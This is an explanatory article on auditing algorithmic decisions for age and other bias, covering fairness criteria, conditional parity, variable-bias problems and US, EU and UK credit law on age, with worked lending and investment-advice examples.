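| | B | 60% | 100% | 20% | 83% | 100% |
| Error rates | A | 74% | 90% | 10% | 97% | 69% |
| | B | 50% | 90% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
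| Predictive values | A | 80% | 95% | 20% | 95% | 80% |
| | B | 40% | 76% | 4% | 95% | 80% |

To equalise approval rates at 60%, the lender refuses 20 people in group A who would have repaid and lends to 10 people in group B who will default. It approves all 50 creditworthy applicants in group B, a rate of 100%. (Chhun and colleagues give this rate as 80%, an arithmetic error that doesn't affect their conclusion.) Equalising error rates produces a 24-point gap in approval rates. Equalising predictive values widens the gap to 40 points, and creditworthy people in group B are noticeably less likely to get a loan than those in group A.

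### Why the lender can't pass every test

The lender's problem comes from the difference between 80 and 50. When groups have different base rates, or shares of people for whom "yes" is the right answer, no decision rule that is useful but fallible can fully satisfy any two of the three criteria.

Let p be the share of a group that would repay, t the share of its creditworthy applicants whom the lender approves, and f the share of its other applicants whom the lender approves. The group's approval rate is

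t × p + f × (1 − p).

Under error-rate parity, t and f are the same in both groups, so the gap in approval rates is (t − f) multiplied by the difference in p. In the lender's case, that is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, the gap between 74% and 50%. The gap disappears only if the groups repay at the same rate or if t equals f, which would mean the lender approves bad borrowers as readily as good ones.

Error-rate parity also conflicts with predictive parity. Among approved borrowers, the ratio of those who repay to those who default is

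(t / f) × p / (1 − p).

With t at 90% and f at 10%, the lender's screening multiplies each group's ratio of good to bad borrowers by nine. The ratio rises from 4 to 36 in group A and from 1 to 9 in group B, so the same screening leaves a riskier set of approved borrowers in group B. A lender that never made a mistake would not face this conflict, since all its approved borrowers would repay and everyone it refused would have defaulted.

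The remaining pair is equal approval rates and predictive parity. Let r be the approval rate, v the share of approved applicants who repay and w the share of refused applicants who would default. Everyone who would repay is either approved or refused, so

p = r × v + (1 − r) × (1 − w).

If r, v and w are the same in both groups, p must be the same too, and it isn't.

Chhun and colleagues state the result without exceptions, but one of their examples is an exception. A lender that approves half of each group at random passes two of the three tests, equal approval rates and equal error rates, because its decisions don't depend on whether applicants can repay.

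The conflict has caused a famous argument over COMPAS, a score some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Chhun and colleagues report that the news organisation ProPublica found the score wrongly rated black defendants as high risk about twice as often as white ones (45% against 23%). The score's defenders replied that among defendants rated high risk, similar proportions of each group went on to reoffend. Both could be right, because ProPublica measured error rates and the defenders measured predictive values.

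An auditor therefore has to choose a test before looking at the results, because otherwise a firm could nearly always find one it passes. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, list several criteria for choosing a test, including whether base rates differ between groups and whether there is a regulation to enforce. Both matter for the advice tool. Chhun and colleagues think unconditional parity is relevant only when the groups have fairly similar levels of risk and similar data, which rules it out as a standard for comparing 35-year-olds with 70-year-olds on investment horizon.

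The other two tests are hard to apply in practice because they require knowing the right answer. A lender learns whether its borrowers repay, but it has to estimate whether the people it refused would have. The problem is worse in investment advice, where even the outcome doesn't show whether the advice was suitable. A growth portfolio may have been suitable for a client with 30 years to wait even if it lost a third of its value, and reckless for a client who needed the money in a year even if it did well. An auditor could use time horizon as a stand-in for the right answer, but that comes close to comparing only clients with the same horizon.

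### Changing only the client's age

Another simple method is the substitution test, which requires neither group rates nor right answers. The auditor changes the age in a client's file from 35 to 70, leaves everything else alone and runs the tool again. If f(x, a) is the output for a client of age a with other details x, the tool passes when f(x, 35) = f(x, 70) for every x the auditor tries. If the tool gives varying answers to the same question, as many chatbots do, the auditor must run each version of the file many times and compare how often each answer appears.

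The advice tool gets a perfect result on the substitution test because it never looks at age, so changing the age doesn't affect its output. It still fails the four-fifths rule, with a ratio of 0.47, because that ratio reflects who the clients are, while the substitution test isolates the effect of a single form entry.

A similar idea appears in Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, a founding paper of the field. They propose that a system should treat similar individuals similarly, and they express this as

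D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

Here M(x) is the set of person x's probabilities of each possible outcome, and D measures how much two such sets differ. The distance d measures how much the two people differ in ways relevant to the decision. If two clients differ only in age and age is irrelevant, d is zero and their chances must be identical. If age is relevant, d is above zero and the rule allows some difference in their chances.

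Dwork and colleagues also prove that this rule guarantees equal rates between groups only when the groups have a similar make-up. The firm's two age groups don't, because half the clients in either group would need a different horizon for it to match the other.

The result then depends on d, the distance between two people, and Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that finding it is one of the hardest parts of their scheme. They say a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it. A substitution test skips this step because it treats d as zero whenever only age has changed.

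That assumption fails when age is the only clue to the client's horizon. Suppose someone types "I'm 70 and have £50,000 to invest" and nothing else. Among the firm's clients, 30% of people that age have a long horizon, compared with 80% of those under 50. A tool that makes the best guess from age will suggest something cautious to the 70-year-old and shares to a 35-year-old who types the same thing, so it will fail the test. In personal advice, it is usually better to ask when the client needs the money, and a firm that guesses when it could ask may be breaking the suitability rule anyway. But a firm can't always ask. For example, a target-date fund for workers who never chose their investments is lawful, even though it would fail every substitution test on age.

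The method can also pass a tool that it should fail. If the tool has learned to treat "retired" or "drawing a state pension" as a sign of timidity, changing only the stated age may not change the output, because those details remain. Changing them too would alter facts that could properly affect the advice. Some substitutions also produce implausible clients, such as a 35-year-old who retired after a 40-year career, and the tool's answer about such a person is weak evidence of how it treats real clients.

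### The case for unconditional parity

Unconditional parity is still attractive, mainly because the auditor needs only the tool's outputs and each client's group. Nobody has to decide which differences between clients are legitimate, a decision that is open to abuse. Suppose the firm's records include a "risk appetite" score assigned by human advisers who tended to assume that older people were timid. An auditor who adjusts for the score would treat the resulting gap between age groups as explained, while an unadjusted comparison would still show it.

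Past lending decisions also shape the outcomes used as correct answers in an error-rate test, because repayment records exist only for people to whom lenders chose to lend. Unconditional parity does not use these records.

These are good reasons to use the parity test as an alarm, much as the 1978 guidelines did. Under those guidelines, an employer generally had to produce evidence for its employment test if the ratio fell below 0.8. For the advice tool, a ratio of 0.47 would prompt someone to ask why older clients get so few growth portfolios, and the firm could answer with its data on time horizons. Resolving a false alarm this way would take little effort. If the firm had no such data, the parity test would have revealed an important problem.

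A parity test can also miss a real problem. Suppose the firm sells a cash fund for people who need their money soon, including 700 of its older clients and 200 of its younger ones. If the tool recommends the fund to 200 people in each group, the ratio is exactly 1, but at least 500 older clients who probably need the fund don't get the recommendation. Insurers, lenders and advisers who investigate only gaps would never look at this product, so an auditor also has to check for equal rates where clients' needs differ.

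## What changes when the test compares only people in similar situations?

The advice tool's 35-point gap disappears when an auditor compares only clients with the same time horizon. Among the 800 younger and 300 older clients with a long horizon, the tool offers a growth portfolio to 80% of each group. Among those with a short horizon, it offers one to 10% of each group.

This comparison is a test of conditional parity, which requires equal rates of a decision across groups among people who share the same values of chosen legitimate factors. A legitimate factor is a characteristic that the law or the purpose of the decision allows, or obliges, the decision-maker to use. In symbols,

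P(D = 1 | A = a, L = l)

must be the same for every age group a, at each value l of the legitimate factors L. As before, D = 1 means that the tool offers a growth portfolio. Here L is time horizon and has only two values, but it could combine several factors, such as horizon, income and debts.

Conditional parity only shows whether age still makes a difference among clients with the same investment horizon, not whether the advice is good. A tool that offered growth portfolios to half the clients at every horizon would pass the test but be useless.

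### Where the measure comes from

For autumn 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of the men who applied to its graduate programmes and 35% of the women. When statisticians compared men and women who had applied to the same department, the apparent bias against women disappeared, because women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders applied this reasoning to automated decisions in *Handling Conditional Discrimination* (2011) and developed it further in a journal article, *Quantifying explainable discrimination and removing illegal discrimination in automated decision making* (Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders, 2013). They objected to software that forced overall rates to be equal. If women in a dataset work fewer hours than men, a model that assigns both groups the same average salary gives men lower hourly pay.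 They proposed removing only the part of a gap that no accepted factor explains.

In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) call this requirement "conditional statistical parity" and apply it to court decisions to detain defendants before trial. For example, judges would have to detain black and white defendants with the same number of prior convictions at the same rate. They warn that the requirement may not reduce racial disparities. A court that meets it can still detain one group far more often if that group has more convictions on average.

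Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, propose a version for European courts, which they call conditional demographic disparity. They compare the make-up of the people who gain from a decision with the make-up of those who lose. For people who share a set of attributes R,

A_R = protected people who gain ÷ everyone who gains

D_R = protected people who lose ÷ everyone who loses

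and there is a disparity when D_R is greater than A_R. The two shares are equal exactly when the groups succeed at equal rates, so this agrees with conditional parity. The difference is in the use. Wachter and colleagues want it reported as a size, with no pass mark, so that a judge can weigh it against the firm's reasons.

They also wanted to replace a cruder test they found in EU case law, in which a rule looks suspect if the protected group makes up most of the people it harms. Suppose a company with 100 white and 10 black employees makes a decision that harms all 10 black employees and 10 of the white ones. The company would pass that test, because black employees are only half of those harmed.

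Making two groups' overall rates more equal can make the rates less equal among people in similar situations. Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues (2023), in *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws*, trained models on the COMPAS court data to predict reoffending, then added a constraint that pushed black and white defendants' overall rates closer together. The ratio between those rates rose from 0.72 to 0.82, where 1 is equality. But their conditional measure, which compared people with similar numbers of past convictions, fell from 0.71 to 0.57. On law-school admissions data, a similar constraint improved both measures for race. The experiment is good evidence that the two measures can move in opposite directions. Because the researchers chose the comparison factors themselves and call the choice arbitrary, it is weak evidence about what is fair to defendants.

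### How much of a gap does horizon explain?

Suppose an overcautious tool makes the same offers as the original, except that it offers growth portfolios to only 60% of older clients with a long horizon. It makes the offer to 180 older clients with a long horizon and 70 with a short one, or 25% of all older clients, so the overall gap grows to 41 points. The tool also fails conditional parity, because among clients with a long horizon it makes the offer to 80% of younger clients but only 60% of older ones. In Wachter and colleagues' terms, older clients are 22% of the long-horizon clients who get the offer and 43% of those who don't.

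Most of the 41 points still come from horizon. To find out how many, the auditor works out what the gap would be if both age groups got growth portfolios at the same rate at each horizon. If s(l) is that common rate, the explained part of the gap is the sum, over all horizons l, of

[P(L = l | younger) − P(L = l | older)] × s(l).

Using the younger clients' rates as the standard, the difference in horizons explains (0.8 − 0.3) × 0.8 + (0.2 − 0.7) × 0.1, or 35 points, of the gap. The other 6 points are the residual gap, the part of a disparity that legitimate factors don't explain. This equals 60 older clients who would have received a growth portfolio if the tool had treated them like younger clients with the same horizon.

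However, the residual gap in these 2,000 recommendations is 6, 11 or 16 points, depending on which rates are used as the standard. Žliobaitė and colleagues use the average of the two groups' rates, because they assume that bias helps one group about as much as it hurts the other. For long-horizon clients the average is 70%, which makes the explained part 30 points and the residual 11. Using the older clients' rates instead makes the explained part 25 points and the residual 16.

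The choice implies a view about which clients the tool is treating wrongly. If 80% is the right rate for people with decades to invest, 60 older clients are missing out on shares that would suit them. If 60% is right, the tool is putting 160 younger clients into shares that don't suit them, and it is treating the older clients correctly. No formula can determine which rate is right, so someone has to review the advice itself.

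European case law gives some support for using the better-treated group as the standard. Weerts and colleagues cite *Milkova*, in which the Court of Justice said that the remedy for discrimination is to give the disadvantaged group the same advantages as the favoured one. This standard suits long-horizon clients reasonably well, since a growth portfolio usually benefits them. A residual gap means little unless the auditor states which standard was used.

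### Which factors may the auditor hold fixed?

Health researchers have argued for years about which factors a fair comparison may adjust for. Jackson (2019), in *Meaningful causal decompositions in health equity research*, calls these factors "allowable" covariates (a covariate is any other measured characteristic). He argues that choosing them is a value judgement about which differences are fair, and that researchers often make this judgement by accident when they adjust for whatever their statistical method needs.

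His example is a health system that treats high blood pressure less successfully in black patients than in white ones. Suppose doctors are also slower to step up treatment for black patients. A researcher studying those decisions should compare patients with the same blood pressure and diabetes status, because a good doctor would consider both. Education and income should not affect the medical decision, and adjusting for them would hide any racial difference in treatment that worked through poverty.

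A factor can be allowable for one purpose and not for another. Diabetes is a proper reason to treat two patients differently, but Jackson thinks a researcher studying why black patients end up in worse health might reasonably not adjust for it, because clinics can manage diabetes and may be failing to. However, a body that ranked clinics without adjusting for such conditions would give them a reason to avoid complicated patients. Similarly, a regulator that ranked advice firms by their raw age gaps could give them a reason to turn away 70-year-olds who need their money soon, since doing so could improve their scores.

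Age is usually among the first things health researchers adjust for. Black patients in the United States are typically younger than white patients, and blood pressure is harder to control in older people, so a comparison that ignores age would understate the racial gap in blood pressure control. An audit for age bias can't adjust for age, because comparing people of the same age leaves no age groups to compare. American advice rules list age in the customer profile, so an auditor who copied the whole list into L could not test for age bias. The auditor can instead use the factors that age partly indicates, such as time horizon, need for ready cash and ability to bear losses.

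Someone other than the firm should help choose the factors that make people's situations similar. Žliobaitė and colleagues assume that the law or an expert in the field names these factors. Wachter and colleagues want courts to settle them case by case, since a firm that chooses its own will tend to pick those that make it look fair. Financial firms have less freedom to do this than most, because suitability rules already name many of the facts an adviser must consider.

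### When the firm derives the factor from age

Suppose a third firm never asks clients when they need their money. Its software, which we'll call the guessing tool, uses other information to correctly record whether clients under 50 have a long or short horizon, but it records a short horizon for everyone aged 65 or over. Like the others, it offers growth portfolios to 80% of clients with a recorded long horizon and 10% of those with a recorded short one.

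All 1,000 older clients now have a 10% chance of a growth portfolio, the same as younger clients whose recorded horizon is short. The tool therefore shows no gap between older and younger clients with the same recorded horizon. But 300 of those older clients actually have decades to invest, and they get growth portfolios 10% of the time, while younger clients with decades to invest get them 80% of the time.

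| | Original tool | Overcautious tool | Guessing tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger clients offered growth | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| Older clients offered growth | 31% | 25% | 10% |
| Overall gap | 35 points | 41 points | 56 points |
| Explained by recorded horizon | 35 points | 35 points | 56 points |
| Residual gap | 0 points | 6 points | 0 points |
| Gap among clients whose true horizon is long | 0 points | 20 points | 70 points |

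(The explained and residual parts use the younger clients' rates as the standard.)

The guessing tool has the largest overall gap and does the most harm, yet its residual gap is as small as the original tool's. The auditor meant to hold a legitimate factor fixed, but the column labelled "horizon" was a proxy for age. With the true horizons, the same calculation would explain only 35 of the 56 points. The other 21 points come from the 210 older clients who lose a growth portfolio because the firm didn't ask them about their horizon.

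Žliobaitė and colleagues found a mild version of this problem in American census data, where a "relationship" column accounted for much of the income gap between men and women. Two of its values were "husband" and "wife", so the column largely recorded sex. They left it to lawyers to decide whether such a factor could justify any difference. Their method also assumes that past decision-makers discriminated only by using the protected trait directly, with no bias hidden in other variables, which isn't true of the guessing tool.

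No older client has a recorded long horizon, which is a warning sign. P(D = 1 | older, long) therefore has no value, and the auditor can't compare the two age groups among long-horizon clients. Jackson notes that adjustment works only if both groups appear at the relevant values of the allowable factors. Software that skips empty cells would report a clean result based on short-horizon clients alone. The auditor should find out why the cell is empty, and could ask a sample of older clients when they need their money. Statistical tests can help show whether a variable is a proxy, but they can't recover answers the firm never collected.

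The problem would be harder to spot if the firm asked everyone about their horizon but its form defaulted to "short" for pensioners. A few older clients would change the default and appear in the long-horizon cell, so the comparison would look complete.

### Holding too little fixed, or too much

A tool that ignores age could produce the same 20-point gap among long-horizon clients that looks like age bias in the overcautious tool. Suppose it considers both a client's time horizon and whether they could bear a large loss. It offers a growth portfolio to every long-horizon client who could bear the loss and to 20% of those who couldn't. Of the 800 younger long-horizon clients, 600 could bear the loss, and of the 300 older ones, 150 could. The tool then makes 600 + 40 = 640 offers to the younger group and 150 + 30 = 180 to the older one, the same numbers as the overcautious tool.

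An auditor who held only horizon fixed would have gotten a result with omitted-variable bias, because the comparison would leave out a relevant factor that differs between the groups. Acting on that result would do harm. To bring older long-horizon clients up to 80%, the firm would have to offer growth portfolios to 60 more of them. All 150 older clients who could bear a large loss already have growth portfolios, so all 60 offers would go to clients who couldn't.

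Holding more things fixed can introduce included-variable bias, which arises when the auditor holds fixed something that shouldn't count. Suppose the extra column is the "risk appetite" score from advisers who assumed that older people were timid. The numbers could be identical, with high scores for 600 younger clients and 150 older ones. Adjusting for the score would again remove the gap, but this time it would hide the discrimination. The auditor can't distinguish the two cases from the data alone, and has to know where the column came from and whether it measures anything that matters to the advice.

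The standard legal illustration is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 US Supreme Court case. The company required a high-school diploma for promotion, which excluded most of its black employees, and the court found that the diploma had little to do with doing the job. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) quotes the legal scholar Ian Ayres on what would happen if a statistician compared only workers with the same education. The racial gap would probably shrink, because the comparison would remove the effect of the diploma rule, which was the practice being challenged.

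Jung and colleagues measured the effect using 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped and 57% of the black people, so the odds of a frisk (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) were about 1.7 times as high for black pedestrians. When the researchers adjusted for everything recorded before the frisk, this ratio fell to about 1.2. Some of those records had little bearing on whether someone was armed, including "furtive movements", which correlated with race.

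They then replaced the long list of controls with a single number, the estimated probability μ that a frisk would find a weapon. Their model is

log odds of a frisk = θ + g(μ),

where θ is zero for white pedestrians and measures how much more or less often officers frisk another group at the same risk, and g lets the frisk rate vary with risk. Any characteristic can enter the estimate of μ, but it counts only as far as it predicts weapons. On this measure, black pedestrians had about twice the odds of a frisk, which is worse than the raw figure. White people whom the police stopped were more likely to be armed (2.7% against 1.5%), so risk alone would have meant fewer frisks of black pedestrians.

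The records could still omit important evidence, such as how someone answered an officer's questions. Jung and colleagues therefore calculated what would happen if an unrecorded factor tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon. A gap between black and white pedestrians remained. This calculation addresses omitted-variable bias much better than adding every available variable, because it shows how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to account for the gap.

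The method suits decisions with a clear, measurable aim, such as lending, where the probability of repayment could replace μ. Investment advice has no such measure, so an auditor of advice still has to choose and defend each factor.

### When the cells run out of people

Each added factor divides the clients into smaller groups. Suppose an auditor groups the firm's 2,000 clients by two investment horizons, five levels of risk tolerance, four bands of wealth and three levels of experience. That makes 120 cells, with an average of about eight younger and eight older clients in each. If every client in such a cell had a 50% chance of being offered a growth portfolio, regardless of age, chance alone would produce a gap of 25 percentage points or more between the two age groups nearly half the time.

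Almost any tool would therefore fail if conditional parity strictly required equal rates in every cell. Wachter and colleagues recommend testing a cell on its own only if there was good reason to suspect it before anyone looked at the figures. Otherwise, they would average the cells, weighting each by the number of people in it. For six large Berkeley departments, the weighted average share of women is 42% among those admitted and 40% among those rejected, a slight difference in their favour.

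But an average can hide gaps in opposite directions. One of the six departments admitted 82% of its female applicants and 62% of its male ones, while another admitted 24% of women and 28% of men. The first gap seems too large to be due to chance, although Wachter and colleagues attribute it to chance because only 108 women applied to that department. With 825 male applicants for comparison, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in ten thousand times.

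Jung and colleagues found a similar pattern between two minority groups in New York. Officers frisked Hispanic pedestrians more often than black pedestrians among people unlikely to be armed, but less often among those most likely to be armed. Whether one group fares worse on average then depends on how many people there are at each level of risk. An advice tool could likewise give advice that is too cautious for wealthy older clients and too risky for poor ones, yet show no gap overall. An auditor can reduce the chance of missing such differences by choosing a few factors in advance, merging levels that call for the same advice, and reporting results for the larger groups alongside the average.

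### Does conditioning preserve past injustice?

Suppose an employer bases each recruit's pay on their last salary, so men and women with the same last salary get the same offer. This practice passes conditional parity given past salary. But women earn less on average, so it carries the old pay gap into the new job. Weerts and colleagues say it could count as indirect discrimination for that reason. The objection applies whenever past unfairness has shaped the factor that the auditor holds fixed.

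The best-known form of this argument is in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell. They hold that EU non-discrimination law aims at substantive equality, which goes beyond applying one rule to everyone and takes account of people's unequal starting points. Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues explain how Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell sort fairness measures on this basis. "Bias-preserving" measures accept the world as the training data records it and require a model to reproduce past error rates for each group. "Bias-transforming" measures compare decision rates, so someone has to decide openly which existing inequalities the system may reflect.

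The argument is therefore aimed mainly at error-rate tests, and it places conditional demographic disparity among the transforming measures. That seems generous, because the employer in the pay example would score perfectly on this measure if past salary were the chosen factor. The measure helps change an unfair status quo only if whoever picks the factors leaves out those shaped by that unfairness.

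Ignoring a factor affected by discrimination is a good remedy for pay, because an employer can offer a woman more than her last job paid without harming her. It is a worse remedy when the factor determines whether the decision will help the person. Someone whose income is low because of discrimination still has a low income, so a lender that ignored it could add to the harm by giving them a loan they can't repay.

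In such cases an auditor can report the gap both with and without the adjustment. Jackson gives the example of transplant waiting lists, where doctors consider how much support a patient will have from family and friends. If black patients have less support, adjusting for it would hide that cause of the racial gap. Without the adjustment, researchers can ask what would happen if someone provided the support. Similarly, the unadjusted gap in a financial audit can suggest a need for a different product or extra help, even when each individual decision was correct.

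The objection is weak when time horizon is used to explain age gaps, because older clients' shorter horizons mostly don't come from past disadvantage. There are exceptions, such as a worker whose employer pushed him out at 60 and who has to live on his savings sooner than he planned. But his horizon is still short, and a portfolio that might lose a third of its value next year would not make up for the lost job.

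The objection applies more strongly to wealth and pension income. A woman who spent twenty years in badly paid part-time work may reach 70 with a small pension and little ability to bear losses, so cautious advice may be right for her. But an auditor who compares only retired men and women with the same pension income will not count a difference in advice that began with unequal pay. A factor that is acceptable to hold fixed when comparing age groups may therefore need a second look when comparing men and women of the same age.

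Past inequality may also have favoured the older group. In *YS v NK*, a case before the EU's Court of Justice, the claimant argued that a cut to a type of large pension common in the 1990s discriminated indirectly by sex, age and property. Weerts and colleagues recount that the court's Advocate General, who advises the judges, reasoned that any heavier effect on older men would reflect the higher pay and senior posts that men had held. She thought the cut needed less justification because it did not worsen the existing inequality between the sexes.

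## What do credit law and lending data say about age?

The law gives more guidance to auditors of lending than to auditors of investment advice. American credit law specifies when a lender may consider an applicant's age, and two federal rules set minimum ages for particular products. Lenders also record whom they refused and who repaid, so researchers can estimate how much of an age gap results from such rules.

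### When an American lender may use age

Regulation B generally bans lenders from considering an adult applicant's age. The exceptions, in the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, depend on how the lender makes its decisions.

A credit scoring system may use age directly to predict repayment if it is "demonstrably and statistically sound", roughly meaning that the lender built it from the records of good and bad borrowers and rechecks it from time to time. The system may not count age against anyone aged 62 or over. If it awards points by age, these applicants must get at least as many points as the best-scoring younger group.

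Suppose a lender's records support 10 points for applicants aged 18 to 29, 40 points for those aged 30 to 44, 30 points for those aged 45 to 61, and 20 points for those 62 and older. The lender may use the first three figures but must raise the last to at least 40. A 61-year-old can therefore score ten points less than a 44-year-old, then gain at least ten points on turning 62. The lender may also leave age out entirely, so the law requires this difference only from lenders that score age. Applicants under 62 have no similar protection, so a lender may score 25-year-olds lower than 40-year-olds if the statistics behind the gap are sound.

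Regulation B defines a "judgmental system" as "any system" that doesn't meet the statistical standard. A 2005 letter from the NCUA, the federal regulator of credit unions, quotes this definition. It includes a loan officer's decision, and presumably a chatbot that rates applications if the lender has never tested its ratings against repayment records.

In a judgmental system, a lender may consider age only to assess a "pertinent element of creditworthiness" in the individual case. It can't reject someone for being 60, but it can consider whether an applicant close to retirement will have enough income to repay and, if the loan is likely to outlast the borrower, whether the mortgaged house would cover the debt. A buyer who puts 5% down on a $300,000 house has only $15,000 of equity, and selling the house could cost more than that. The CFPB commentary suggests that an elderly applicant who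 doesn't qualify for such a loan might qualify with a larger down payment or a shorter term.

Considering age can also help the applicant. A loan officer may take age into account when judging job history, since a year in the same job may look unstable for a 50-year-old but normal for a 23-year-old.

So a lender can lawfully use a fact in one system but not in another. If the house offers little security, a loan officer may consider that a 75-year-old applicant will probably die before a 30-year mortgage ends. But a scoring system can't deduct points from every 75-year-old for that reason, even if the mortality statistics are accurate. An auditor who finds a low approval rate among 75-year-olds therefore has to find out which part of the process produced it.

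Some lenders use a separate scorecard for young applicants. BankersOnline, a compliance website, describes a common split between people aged 25 and under and everyone else. It warns that a lender may have a problem if a 63-year-old fails on the scorecard for older applicants but would have passed on the one for younger applicants. The current commentary largely removes this worry, because a system with one card for a narrow group of young people and another for all older applicants does not count as scoring age. A system that puts elderly applicants on a narrower card does count, and that card can't treat being elderly as a negative.

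### Products with a minimum age

The Credit CARD Act of 2009 restricted credit cards for people under 21. Under the CFPB's *§ 1026.51 Ability to Pay*, a card issuer must consider whether an applicant of any age can afford the minimum payments. For applicants under 21, the issuer also needs a written application and either evidence that they can make the payments independently or a co-signer aged 21 or over who can pay.

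The difference matters most for people with no earnings. Suppose two applicants, aged 20 and 21, each have a partner who keeps a salary in a separate account but regularly pays the applicant's expenses. The issuer may count that salary as income for the 21-year-old but not for the 20-year-old. According to the CFPB commentary, an issuer that follows this rule doesn't violate Regulation B.

The issuer still has some choice. It may ignore a partner's salary for applicants of every age, which would remove most of the difference between the two applicants. But it would then refuse cards to more adults who look after a home while their partner earns the money.

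Reverse mortgages have a much higher minimum age. In a reverse mortgage, a lender pays a homeowner, who usually repays nothing until they die, sell the house or move out. For the federally insured version, the eCFR's *§ 206.33 Age of borrower* requires the youngest borrower to be at least 62. A lender that offers only these loans approves nobody younger, so it would fail any test of equal approval rates between people above and below that age.

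Age also affects the size of the loan. HUD's *HECM Principal Limit* lists the youngest borrower's age as one of three things that determine the maximum, along with the expected interest rate and the value of the home up to a cap. The reason is compound interest. If a lender pays out L at an annual interest rate r, the debt after T years is

L × (1 + r)^T.

Suppose a lender offers a reverse mortgage at 6% interest on a house that stays worth $400,000. If the lender expects the loan to run for 25 years, it can lend about $93,000 at the start, and the debt will grow to the full value of the house by the end. If it expects 10 years, it can lend about $223,000. The official limits are more complicated, but they also let older borrowers take more. A long time horizon therefore reduces how much a younger client can borrow through a reverse mortgage, although it helps one who wants to buy shares.

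### Affordability in Europe and Britain

EU law sets no maximum age for borrowers. The Mortgage Credit Directive of 2014 and the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 require lenders to assess whether applicants can repay, and to lend only when repayment is likely. The 2023 directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, also bans discrimination in access to credit on any ground listed in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including age. Lenders may still offer different conditions if objective criteria justify them.

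Age affects the affordability check mainly through retirement. Under the European Banking Authority's 2020 guidelines on lending, banks should consider a borrower's likely income in retirement if the loan will run that long. Suppose two people, aged 35 and 60, each earn €4,000 a month and apply for a 25-year mortgage that costs €1,200 a month. The 35-year-old will finish paying at 60 and can expect to spend 30% of their salary on the loan until then. The 60-year-old will retire in a few years on a pension of €2,200 a month, and the payment will then take up 55% of it.

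The rules may well require the bank to refuse the older applicant or offer a smaller loan. They would not if the pension were €3,500, because the payment would take up only 34% of it. A bank that refuses every loan due to end after the borrower turns 75 therefore goes further than the affordability rules require, and needs a separate justification for doing so. Chhun and colleagues list income, financial stability and existing debts among the economic factors that can make a refusal lawful, and a fixed age limit is at best a rough substitute for these.

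British lenders have more freedom than American ones. Since October 2012 the Equality Act 2010 has contained an exception that allows age discrimination in financial services, including credit. If a lender considers age when it assesses risk, it must rely on information that is relevant and from a source it is reasonable to trust. The act's general defence for age discrimination requires a lender to show that its policy is proportionate, but a lender within this exception doesn't have to. It could therefore lawfully set a maximum age that would be illegal in the United States, though the exception doesn't require one.

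### Why do lenders refuse more older mortgage applicants?

Amornsiripanitch (2023), in *The Age Gap in Mortgage Access*, examined about 4.2 million American applications from 2018 to 2021. In each one, one borrower asked to refinance a home with a 30-year fixed-rate mortgage, without taking out cash. Refinancing applicants are easier to compare than homebuyers because they all already own homes. Homebuyers include owners and renters, whose finances differ greatly, and the data don't distinguish between them.

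Lenders refused 15% of these applications. Amornsiripanitch compared applicants with similar credit scores, incomes, debts and loans who applied in the same neighbourhood and month. Compared with the rate for applicants aged 18 to 24, refusal rates were higher by about 1 percentage point for those in their fifties, 2 points for those in their sixties, and 4.5 points for those aged 70 and over. In the same data, Black and Hispanic applicants had refusal rates 1 to 2 points higher than white applicants.

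*Management Science* accepted a later version of the study in 2026, with a different sample of 7.5 million applications for purchases and refinancing. Amornsiripanitch's *Online Appendix* reports refinancing results separately, for both lenders' decisions and the recommendations of automated underwriting systems, the software that most mortgage lenders run before deciding. The figures below are the percentage-point differences between each age group's refusal rate and that of applicants aged 18 to 29.

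| Age | Lender refused, unadjusted | Lender refused, adjusted | Software refused, unadjusted | Software refused, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30–39 | 0.00 | 0.54 | −0.07 | 0.12 |
| 40–49 | 1.22 | 1.14 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 50–59 | 2.57 | 1.72 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 60–69 | 3.48 | 2.32 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 70 and over | 5.39 | 3.85 | 0.20 | −0.07 |

The adjusted figures for lenders compare applicants who applied to the same lender and got the same recommendation from the software. Most of the gap at age 70 remains after this adjustment. This seems odd at first, because older applicants look like good risks. Across the whole sample, those aged 70 and over had an average credit score of 773 and were borrowing 63% of the home's value, compared with 746 and 87% for those under 30.

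The software's refusals show no significant gap at age 70, so the lenders' extra refusals seem to come from a later stage, such as when someone values the house or checks the applicant's documents. (The software did approve older applicants less often in the 2023 sample, but that count treated cases with too little information as non-approvals.) One might expect this pattern under Regulation B, which bars scoring systems from marking down applicants aged 62 and over but lets loan officers consider whether a loan will outlast the borrower.

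Several results suggest that lenders consider an applicant's risk of death. Refusals rise faster in old age, as death rates do. Among men aged 70 and over, each additional year adds about 0.20 percentage points to the refusal rate, compared with 0.07 among women, who tend to live longer. The abstract of the published *The Age Gap in Mortgage Access* reports that tests using the COVID-19 pandemic also attribute part of the gap to the risk of death. Lenders are also more likely to refuse older applicants on the grounds that the house offers too little security. The risk of death could explain this too, but so could the simpler possibility that some older owners can't afford repairs and their homes lose value.

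There is less evidence of prejudice. The gap at 70 was, if anything, smaller in counties where a few lenders dominated the market. Prejudice should make it larger there, because lenders facing little competition can more easily absorb the losses from refusing good customers. The gap was also not significantly larger in states where people showed more bias against older people on psychological tests, although such a link did appear for applicants in their forties and fifties.

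The adjusted gap at 70, for purchases and refinancing combined, was 1.6 points at traditional lenders and 5.3 points at "fintech" lenders, which do most of their business online. This difference is hard to explain by loan officers' judgement alone, because lenders that automate more of the process should then have smaller gaps. Perhaps older applicants have more trouble supplying documents online, but the figures aren't enough to confirm that.

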